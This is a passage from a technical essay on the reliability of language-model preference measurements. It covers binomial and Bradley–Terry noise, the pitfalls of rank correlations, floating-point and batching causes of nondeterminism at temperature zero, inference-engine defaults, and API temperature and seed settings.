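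Some of those flips probably come from position bias, since the order of the replies varied at random. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, so the average would be lower for an ordinary mix of replies. But adaptive preference experiments also seek out close pairs, so they are likely to collect many unstable ones.

The formula assumes independent answers. At temperature zero, repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical, so ten of them provide little more information about the strength of a preference than one. Repeating a question at temperature zero is still useful as a check on the software.

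### How a fit over many pairs averages the noise

A noisy choice rate for one pair does less damage than it might seem to, because each fitted utility depends on many pairs. In a Bradley–Terry model, an answer with choice rate $p$ contributes an amount of information $p(1-p)$ about the gap between the two log strengths. If the strengths of an outcome's opponents were known, the standard error of its own log strength would be

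$$\text{SE}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

with the sum running over all answers that involve the outcome. In the 500-outcome experiment of Mazeika and colleagues, an outcome appears in about 36 pairs, or 717 answers. If the typical choice rate is 0.9, one pair with 20 answers gives a standard error of 0.75, and all 36 pairs together give 0.12. A gap of 1 on this scale corresponds to a choice rate of 0.73, so 0.75 is a very large error and 0.12 a modest one.

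This calculation takes for granted that a single ranking explains the choices. A model may also have quirks about particular pairs, such as a liking for the horse over the kayak that its other choices don't predict. Asking about the same pair again measures the quirk more precisely but doesn't average it out. If the quirks have a standard deviation of $\tau$ in log strength, and the researcher asks about $m$ pairs per outcome with $K$ answers each, the variance of the outcome's strength is roughly

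$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{1}{Kp(1-p)}\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$, chosen for illustration, the standard error for 36 pairs and 20 answers per pair is 0.21. Doubling the answers per pair reduces it to 0.19, while doubling the number of pairs for the same money reduces it to 0.15. Once each pair has a moderate number of answers, adding new pairs reduces the error more than collecting more answers for existing ones.

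Knowledge tests clearly show the same averaging. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a multiple-choice benchmark ten times on several open models and counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer at least nine times. At temperature 1, Meta's small Llama 3 8B did so on only 11% of questions, yet its overall accuracy was 42.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between repetitions. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 94% of questions at the same temperature, and its accuracy also barely changed between repetitions. This stability helps researchers who only need the average, but anyone who wants to quote a particular choice, such as which of two lives a model would save, needs repeated answers to that question.

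### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

If a model's whole reply is one token, the probabilities it computes for the two answer tokens are the choice rates that endless repetition would give, so they can be read directly instead of estimated by sampling. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for pairs of short moral scenarios labelled "1" and "2". It divides the probability of each label by the sum of the two, which gives one choice probability for each pair and order. The temperature is set to 1 so that the model's probabilities are not rescaled. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses a similar measure to estimate how a model's demand for a brand of diapers changes with the price.

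Many companies don't give access to these probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but the equivalent was unavailable for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models in the comparison. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that most providers still return only the top few. The top few are usually enough for a choice between two letters, but not for a choice among 300 airports, whose three-letter codes can take several tokens each.

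The probabilities must also reflect the replies the model would actually give. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.3 and "B" with probability 0.1. Dividing by the sum gives a choice rate of 0.75 for "A", but the model would begin 60% of its replies with something else, perhaps a refusal or an explanation, and might then choose differently. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models can tell how coarsely their own numbers have been rounded, avoids first-token probabilities because they often diverge from what models generate. It instead adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer, and keeps the candidates the same length so that longer ones aren't at a disadvantage.

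Estimating a model's preference is harder when the model reasons before answering. The reasoning may almost completely determine the choice before the model gives its final letter, so the probability of that letter will be close to 0 or 1, even though another sample of reasoning could lead to the other choice. In that case, the researcher has to sample many chains of reasoning, and reading the final letter's probability barely reduces the number of samples needed.

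Even probabilities read directly from a model can vary slightly from one request to the next. For this reason, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which includes a prisoner's dilemma with the options "A" and "B", averaged 100 readings of GPT-4o's probabilities.

### Single answers at different temperatures

The most detailed measurement of how far a single answer can be trusted comes from research on refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each. Another language model, acting as judge, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then calculated how often one answer, or the majority of three, matched the majority label from all five seeds:

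| Answers used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate how reliable a single answer is, because that answer is one of the five that determine the majority. If a model refused a request exactly half the time and complied otherwise, a single answer would still match the majority of five 69% of the time. Five seeds are also too few to show what the model would do most often on a borderline request.

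Larsen also reports flip rates, the share of requests whose five labels are not all the same. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, these ranged across the four models from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero and from 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Flip rates always look worse than agreement rates. A request that gets the same label 98% of the time has a 10% chance of showing at least one flip in five tries, and more tries raise that chance. Yagubyan uses the same term for the share of answers outside the majority, so the two studies' flip rates aren't comparable.

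Preference experiments could be more or less stable than this. The replies in Larsen's study run to as many as 512 tokens, which lets small differences grow, and the judge adds noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. A preference experiment with one-letter replies avoids both problems. But Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the time, so most requests were clear-cut for it, whereas preference experiments contain many close pairs. Larsen's results are evidence that temperature matters a great deal, but they are a weaker guide to the error in a preference study.

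Test–retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings of the same test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts this idea from psychology to language models, where differences between sittings come from sampling, rounding and unannounced model updates instead of mood or tiredness. It advises retesting even at temperature zero. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) retested eight models on forced choices between values such as security and tradition in professional dilemmas. After three to four weeks, the models made the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases.

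Lee contrasts this with a second result, in which each model wrote five versions of the same dilemma and chose in each. All five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, and Lee concludes that how the story is told matters more than random noise. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, since five answers have more chances to disagree than two. If models favored one option at the same rate on every question, a retest agreement of 91.7% would correspond to all five answers agreeing about 80% of the time. Five choices between two options always include at least three that agree, so finding this in every case is not evidence of genuine preferences, as Lee takes it to be.

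### Repeating the whole experiment

Repeating single questions leaves out everything else that varies between runs. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) was among the earlier studies to repeat a complete test. In August 2023, the researchers gave Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 57-item questionnaire about values ten times each, with items rated on a six-point scale. They reported good reliability, with Cronbach's alpha from 0.739 to 0.966. But alpha measures whether ratings of items about the same value rise and fall together, and they calculated it by pooling the questionnaires from all four models. Lasting differences between the models would raise alpha even if each model's answers varied from run to run.

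Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' split-half check is more informative. They divided each model's ten questionnaires into two halves and compared the average scores. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation that reflects real differences between the things measured, was 0.851. But the limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences between halves, ran from −0.84 to 1.00. Two halves of the same data could therefore differ by almost a point on a six-point scale, which was within the two-point limit the researchers had set as acceptable. They also posed two dilemmas as forced choices, and all 80 answers matched the option that the questionnaire scores predicted.

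Newer models do not always answer more consistently. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models imitate 340 survey respondents, ten times each. On two survey questions, the intraclass correlations between single runs were 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from correlations that temperature hardly affected their fitted utilities. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the mean utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. In GPT-4o, the number of answers had a larger effect than temperature did, which is consistent with the binomial formula because fewer answers make the choice rates used in the fit noisier.

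The temperature result is less reassuring than it sounds, because uniformly scaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change their correlation with the originals. Temperature divides the logits, so if a model's logits followed its utilities exactly, halving the temperature would double every gap in a Bradley–Terry fit while the correlation between the old and new utilities would still be 1. This scaling wouldn't affect an exchange rate between lives, since both parts of that calculation would scale together, but it would affect comparisons of the size of utility gaps between two models.

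### Five runs of the film experiment

Jee and Shaw's film study separates the two kinds of repetition better than any of these. Of its 200 films, 80 were critically acclaimed, 80 were commercially successful and 40 were both.

All eight models passed both reproducibility tests at temperature zero. Average agreement among ten repeated answers ranged from 0.959 to 1.000, against a pass mark of 0.95, and the disagreements mostly involved films with similar strengths. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Turbo gave perfectly consistent answers in all 400 calls. The average correlation between the rankings from the five runs ranged from 0.831 to 0.925, against a pass mark of 0.80.

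Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation between runs, even though it was one of the three models that never changed an answer when a question was repeated. Randomness in its replies is therefore very unlikely to be the cause. The runs differed in which films were paired and which film in each pair came first. With about 40 comparisons per film in each run, those differences were evidently enough to change the ranking. If Jee and Shaw had only repeated single questions, they would have concluded that Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most reproducible models in the study.

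Rank correlations are hard to picture, but they convert directly into places. With $n$ items and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is defined by the differences $d$ between an item's ranks in the two runs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{\overline{d^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}}$$

The second expression is the typical (root-mean-square) movement of an item. For 200 films, the pass mark, a correlation of 0.80, allows a typical movement of 37 places. Films typically moved 34 places for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the steadiest model. Even at a correlation of 0.98, the typical movement would be 12 places.

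Jee and Shaw based their final ranking on the average of the five runs, which is considerably more stable than a single run. If the runs' errors are independent, the correlation between two such averages would be $5\rho/(1+4\rho)$ by the Spearman–Brown formula, which is 0.96 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.98 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

They also argue that the high correlations show that the adaptive choice of pairs settles on stable estimates. The correlations are fair evidence that random fluctuations don't change the estimates much. But all five runs used the same procedure, so any bias in it would recur in every run and, if anything, raise the correlations.

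Repeating questions at temperature zero can also make results look more significant than they are. GPT-5.4 chose films with both kinds of success over purely acclaimed ones in 52.7% of comparisons, which Jee and Shaw report as significant at the 0.001 level. With a rate that close to 50%, reaching that level takes roughly 3,200 independent comparisons. There are only 3,200 distinct pairs of such films, and every run concentrates on close matches, so many of the pairs probably came up in several runs. A model at temperature zero will mostly repeat its earlier answer when it sees the same pair in the same order. There are then fewer independent answers than comparisons, and the evidence for a preference is weaker than the p-value suggests.

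### Why a high correlation can hide a large shift

Researchers often treat a high correlation between runs as proof that their measurements are precise enough to compare models. The inference fails because a correlation measures the noise relative to the spread of the items. Suppose each run adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every log strength. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between two runs is

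$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.98$$

If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error gives a correlation of 0.74. A researcher could therefore raise the correlation just by adding asteroid impacts and large cash gifts to a list of kayaks and horses. This would not improve the measurement of the kayak, whose log strength would still typically differ by 0.42 between runs, enough to turn an even choice into a 60–40 one.

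*Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate the morality of short sentences from −10 to 10, repeatedly and among varying sets of other sentences. In one set of 68 items, Qwen2.5 32B's ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 3.10, but the reliability of the item averages was 0.99. The reliability was this high because each average covered roughly 14 ratings and because the gap between the most and least moral items was wide. The average for one item still has a standard error of about 0.8, so two models with that much noise could differ by a point on an item without any real difference between them.

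Correlations can also be high between respondents who are supposed to differ. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98. This is unsurprising because the two are political allies, but two runs of one model with the same correlation would be no closer to each other than those two simulated politicians were.

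Noise also causes the opposite error by making models with the same preferences look different. If two models had identical preferences, the expected correlation between their measured rankings would be the square root of the product of their run-to-run correlations. For single runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, that is $\sqrt{0.831 \times 0.925} = 0.88$, so a correlation of 0.88 between them would not be evidence that they disagree about films.

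The most serious weakness concerns shifts that a whole category of items shares. In the film study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 4.5 points in how often they chose films with both kinds of success over purely acclaimed ones, which amounts to about 0.18 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Suppose that between two otherwise identical runs, all 40 films with both kinds of success rise by that amount. If the 200 log strengths have a standard deviation of 1 and these 40 are about average, the correlation between the runs is

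$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.18^2}} = 0.997$$

where 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of films that move and stay. A shift as large as the whole difference between the two models would be practically invisible. At a correlation of 0.98, the 40 films could have risen by 0.51, which would turn an even choice into one of 62%.

Independent errors for individual films, by contrast, largely cancel out in an average over 40 or 80 films. Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore rank individual films dozens of places higher or lower when the experiment is repeated, while its preference for acclaimed films over commercial ones stayed nearly constant. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so it can't show whether a difference between categories is stable.

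The top of a ranking can also be fragile because the leading items are often nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that uses a form of the Bradley–Terry model to rank language models from people's votes between pairs of replies. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. The method searches for the votes whose removal would most affect the result, so losing the same number at random would rarely change the top model. The rest of the ranking, and therefore any rank correlation, could stay almost the same.

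A researcher with several complete runs can avoid these problems by calculating the quantity of interest separately for each run. The film study would then have five win rates for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researcher could compare their spread with the 4.5-point gap.

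## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the same prompt often gets different answers even though the software makes no random draw. Jee and Shaw found this for five of the eight models in their film study. The variation starts with rounding. How much the rounding matters depends on how close the two options are and how much text the model writes before it chooses.

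### How rounding can change the chosen token

Each logit comes from sums of thousands of terms, and the computer keeps only a limited number of digits at each step. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change the result. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

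Such errors affect the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run of an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model chose "know" as the next token, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run of the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits had shrunk from 0.125 to almost zero. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step in one logit.

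The step size depends on the number of bits that the format reserves for the digits:

| Format | Bits for the digits | Step between 16 and 32 | Choice probability at a gap of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 53.1% |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.016 | 50.4% |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 50.00005% |

If the software stores logits of this size in BF16, it cannot represent a gap of 0.02 between "A" and "B", so it records either an exact tie or a gap of at least 0.125. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that different software also breaks exact ties in different ways. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, which for two answer letters is usually "A". LMDeploy, an inference engine, picks one arbitrarily, depending on which parallel computation finishes first.

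### Why the order of addition changes

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. If threads finishing in a random order were responsible, repeating one calculation on a GPU would give varying results. The article's short program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets results that are identical down to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which thread finishes first, but a language model doesn't normally need them to generate text.

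According to the article, the main cause is the number of requests that the server processes together. An inference engine saves time by grouping requests from different users into a batch. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a different request's sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and then adds the partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The software may also switch to different hardware instructions for small batches, which has the same effect.

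A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others are in the batch. Most inference software isn't batch-invariant. The server is still deterministic, because the same requests in the same batches would produce the same outputs. But users can't control what other people send, so the answers they get vary unpredictably. The variation comes from batching rather than the GPU, so it would also happen on CPUs.

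Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

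The ratio of 992 to 8 depends on how often the server used batch sizes that favoured each phrase, and a busier or quieter day could have given a different ratio. It doesn't estimate the model's own probabilities for the two phrases, so answer frequencies at temperature zero can't replace a choice rate measured by sampling.

### The fix and its cost

To make the calculation batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens) and a normalisation step. Each now adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. For example, attention software commonly splits a 1,000-token text into four equal parts when it needs four cores, and into more or fewer parts when the load changes. The new version always uses parts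 of 256 tokens, with a shorter one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Making the output deterministic slowed the software considerably. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement to the attention step, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

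Two widely used inference engines, SGLang and vLLM, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's deterministic mode is about 34% slower on average than its normal mode. LMSYS ran 50 trials per prompt in randomly varying batches. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. At launch, the deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models.

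vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and several Qwen3 models among those tested with its batch-invariant mode, on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The developers still describe the mode as beta. A developer's blog post, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes an automated test of the mode that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. Researchers who rely on such a mode should therefore check it on their own machines by sending the same prompts alone and within a large batch.

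Even a working deterministic mode guarantees repeatable answers only for one combination of software and hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce different values, which it will then repeat just as reliably. Rounding errors remain in deterministic mode and still determine how near-ties are resolved.

### How far hardware and software move the scores

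Researchers noticed that answers vary at temperature zero well before they agreed on why. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues ran the same tests repeatedly at temperature zero in 2024 and found that accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages. Yuan and colleagues cite the 2024 study as also finding that longer outputs are less consistent.

Yuan and colleagues then tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, accuracy varied most for one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The two models without reasoning had standard deviations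 of 1.7 and 1.9 points.

The study's headline figure of "up to 9% variation" is this standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Changing the hardware moved the greedy score about as much as deciding each problem by a coin toss would have, which gives a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between configurations. Most of the differences evidently cancelled out in the average.

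Higher precision removed nearly all the variation. In FP32, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was zero, and only 2.2% of MATH500 answers differed in any token. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. This version uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Averaging many sampled answers also worked. At a temperature of 0.7, the mean accuracy of 64 runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points between configurations for the same model on AIME'24. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several times if the budget allows and using FP32 for a single greedy run. In a preference experiment, repeated sampling is also useful because it measures choice rates.

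Pape and colleagues held the hardware fixed and changed the inference engine. They ran five open models on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, the reference. Every engine used the same GPU, prompts and FP16 models, and ran at temperature zero. Each processed one request at a time, so other users' requests could not affect the result. The researchers repeated each test with twelve seeds.

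On the mathematics, science and programming tests, most engines got exactly the same score all twelve times, but scores differed between engines. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. Both scores had a reported spread of 0.00, so someone who tested only one engine would have seen no sign of a problem.

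Rounding explains little of that 16.6-point difference. Ollama was adding an extra token to the start of the prompt and applying a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Researchers can correct such defaults once they know about them.

Smaller differences remain after the correction. Neither default affected the overall score of Qwen3 4B, but its accuracy on GPQA, a science test, ranged from 34.8% to 38.9% depending on the engine, a difference of eight questions out of 198. Pape and colleagues traced such differences to optimisations such as reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which changes the order in which numbers are added. No optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

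Differences of a few points can reverse a close comparison. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model 35.9% to 33.3% with transformers but lost 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy. This was the only reversal among the 20 combinations of engine and test, but Pape and colleagues point out that most of their models were too far apart for a reversal to be likely. Many preference studies compare models that are much closer together.

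The hidden defaults may matter as much for a one-letter answer as for a long one. A repetition penalty commonly divides a positive logit by a fixed number, which was 1.1 in Ollama. If the penalty applies to both answer letters, it shrinks the gap between them by about 9%. If the software looks back only far enough to find one letter, that letter's logit might fall from 20 to 18.2, enough to overturn an 86% preference for it. Repeating the experiment on the same engine would reproduce this error. The only ways to find it are to inspect the settings or to run some of the questions on a second engine.

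Few papers give readers enough information to check. Pape and colleagues searched for details of the software in 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers without published code named the inference engine.

### One-letter answers and answers after reasoning

A one-letter answer is relatively safe from rounding because only one token can change. Suppose that the logit gaps between options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that rounding can move a gap by up to 0.125. Only about 5% of pairs are close enough to a tie for the answer to change. An adaptive design will include more of these near-ties. The film study is consistent with this explanation, since its unstable answers mostly concerned films of similar strength.

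When a model reasons first, each token is another opportunity for a near-tie to go the other way, and all the later tokens depend on the result. If a fraction $q$ of tokens are close enough to flip and do so independently, the probability that two runs differ somewhere within $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, this probability is 0.1% for a one-letter answer, 10% for a 100-token reason, 63% for 1,000 tokens and 99% for 5,000. This value of $q$ is only illustrative, and the real value varies between models. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models, which adds to the sensitivity caused by their longer outputs.

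Most differences in wording won't affect the choice. For example, a description of Feynman means much the same with "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York". But a flipped token can also change which advantage of an option comes first in the reasoning, which may change the final letter. This may partly explain why some labels in Larsen's refusal experiments changed even at temperature zero.

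As with sampling noise, the average score can stay stable while individual answers change. Pape and colleagues often found that two engines disagreed on many more answers than the difference in their scores suggested, because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### What temperature zero measures

Even without any rounding error, temperature zero changes what the experiment measures. At temperature 1, a gap of 0.02 between the logits of "A" and "B" gives "A" a probability of 50.5%. Temperature zero raises that to 100%, the same as for a gap of 5. All twenty answers to the question would then be "A", and the data would show a unanimous preference.

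At temperature zero, noise is very low and preferences look strong because the model always picks the higher-scoring option, however small the margin. Suppose one model favours acclaimed films over commercial ones by 0.02 logits in every comparison, and another favours commercial films by the same amount. At temperature 1, they choose the acclaimed film 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, respectively. At temperature zero, these figures become 100% and 0% in every run, as long as rounding doesn't interfere. A researcher who judged the difference by its stability would conclude that the two models have opposite tastes in films.

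Real gaps vary from pair to pair, which reduces the exaggeration. If the gaps follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the choice rate at temperature zero is the share of pairs with a gap above zero, or $\Phi(m/s)$. At temperature 1, it is the average of the probabilities over all pairs. For two models that lean in opposite directions by an average of 0.2, the choice rates are:

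| Standard deviation of the gaps | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.5% and 34.5% | 54.7% and 45.3% |
| 1 | 57.9% and 42.1% | 54.1% and 45.9% |
| 3 | 52.7% and 47.3% | 52.3% and 47.7% |

The exaggeration is large when a model's preferences are weak and nearly disappears when most of them are strong. This complicates comparisons between models, which differ in how strong their preferences are. Take two models that both lean towards acclaimed films by an average of 0.2, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 3. At temperature zero, their choice rates are 65.5% and 52.7%. Most of this difference of almost 13 points comes from the spread of the gaps. At temperature 1, the difference would be 2.4 points.

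The 4.5-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the film study would shrink to about 2.3 points at temperature 1 if the logit gaps between the films had a standard deviation of 1 in both models. Nobody can tell from the greedy answers alone whether the standard deviation is 1.

Temperature zero can also hide a preference. With one answer for each order of the options, a pair's choice rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a model prefers the horse to the kayak by 0.3 logits and has a bias of 0.5 logits towards the letter "A". The gap in favour of the horse is 0.8 when the horse is option A and −0.2 when it is option B, so the model answers "A" both times and the horse's choice rate is 0.5. Sampling at temperature 1 would give an average choice rate of 0.57.

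Fitted utilities lose information in a similar way. If greedy answers all followed one ranking, the Bradley–Terry strengths would have no finite estimates. In practice, some answers contradict the ranking, which keeps the estimates finite. The size of a utility gap therefore mainly reflects how consistently the choices follow one ranking, and doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers an option in a single comparison.

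Temperature zero is still a good choice when the question is only which way a model leans. A researcher would need roughly 38,000 sampled answers to distinguish a 50.5% preference from an even one, whereas one greedy answer gives the direction if the gap is larger than the rounding error. A study can meaningfully report the share of pairs on which a model leans towards acclaimed films, provided it describes the figure that way. The figure is misleading if readers take it for the rate at which the model would choose acclaimed films in ordinary use, where the temperature is usually above zero.

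Sampling at temperature 1 is also less sensitive to rounding. If two options are equally likely, a shift of 0.125 in their logit gap moves the choice rate by three points at temperature 1, but it can move the rate from 0% to 100% at temperature zero. Where a provider returns token probabilities, reading them directly is just as robust to rounding and avoids sampling noise.

### Settings that companies still offer

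Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for many recent models. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's interface has returned an error when a request sets a non-default temperature, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). The guide adds that Anthropic never promised identical outputs at temperature zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (November 2026) tells developers to leave out the setting. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes still mention requests that set a temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that older model evidently accepts one. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also accept only the default temperature of 1.

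The newest Claude models also make it harder to get an answer without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 adjust how much they reason before answering, and users cannot turn the reasoning off. An experiment that asks for a single letter may therefore include a hidden chain of thought, in which sampling and rounding can both change the answer. Older experiment code can fail because reasoning tokens count towards the maximum length of a reply, so a low limit meant to enforce a one-letter answer can cut off Claude Fable 5.2 before it writes the letter. Anthropic still offers a setting that turns off this reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

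Instead of a temperature, users can set an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and high for Claude Fable 5.2. A study that compares the two without setting the level would give Claude Fable 5.2 more room to reason. Comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with an older model run at temperature zero is a more serious flaw, because the older model's weak preferences would count as unanimous. Running both at the default temperature avoids this.

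Software between the researcher and the model may silently ignore the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and doesn't return an error. A researcher could then report a run as greedy when the model was sampling at its default temperature. Agno, a library for building AI agents, had a similar bug even with Claude models that supported the setting. *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that Agno's code treated a temperature of 0 as an empty field, so Claude ran at a default close to 1. Agno fixed this in May 2026. To check for such errors, a researcher can ask about a few close pairs twenty times each in a fixed order. If the model replies with one letter and its answers often split 12 to 8 or 14 to 6, the temperature is probably not zero.

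Some companies also let users set a sampling seed, but they don't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. Each response includes a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI updates its systems in ways that affect the model's numerical calculations. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the outputs should be mostly identical. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, is more cautious and says in *Reproducible output* that some variation is "not uncommon" even when all three match. The seed feature may also be disappearing. A user on OpenAI's forum asked in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* why the newer of the company's two main interfaces had no seed parameter and the older one marked it as deprecated.

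Google's Gemini interface also accepts a seed, which Google likewise describes as a best effort to return the same answer. One developer sent Gemini the same photo twice with the same seed and asked for the racing numbers in it. Gemini returned an empty list the first time and the number 11 the second.

A seed cannot prevent such differences because it fixes only the random draw, not the probabilities. To choose between "A" and "B", the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer "A" if the number is below the probability of "A". Suppose that probability is 0.730 in one batch and 0.733 in another. With the same seed, the answer changes only if the draw falls between the two values, which happens in 0.3% of cases. Seeded answers can therefore change on any pair, including those where the model has a clear preference.

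On their own hardware, researchers can exactly repeat a sampled run at temperature 1 by using a fixed seed with the deterministic mode of SGLang or vLLM, which keeps both the probabilities and the draws constant. Each of the twenty answers to a pair needs a different seed, and the researcher needs to record every seed. With one seed for all twenty, the software would make the same draw every time and return the same letter, so even a 50.5% preference would again look unanimous.

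## How provider routing changes the model being tested

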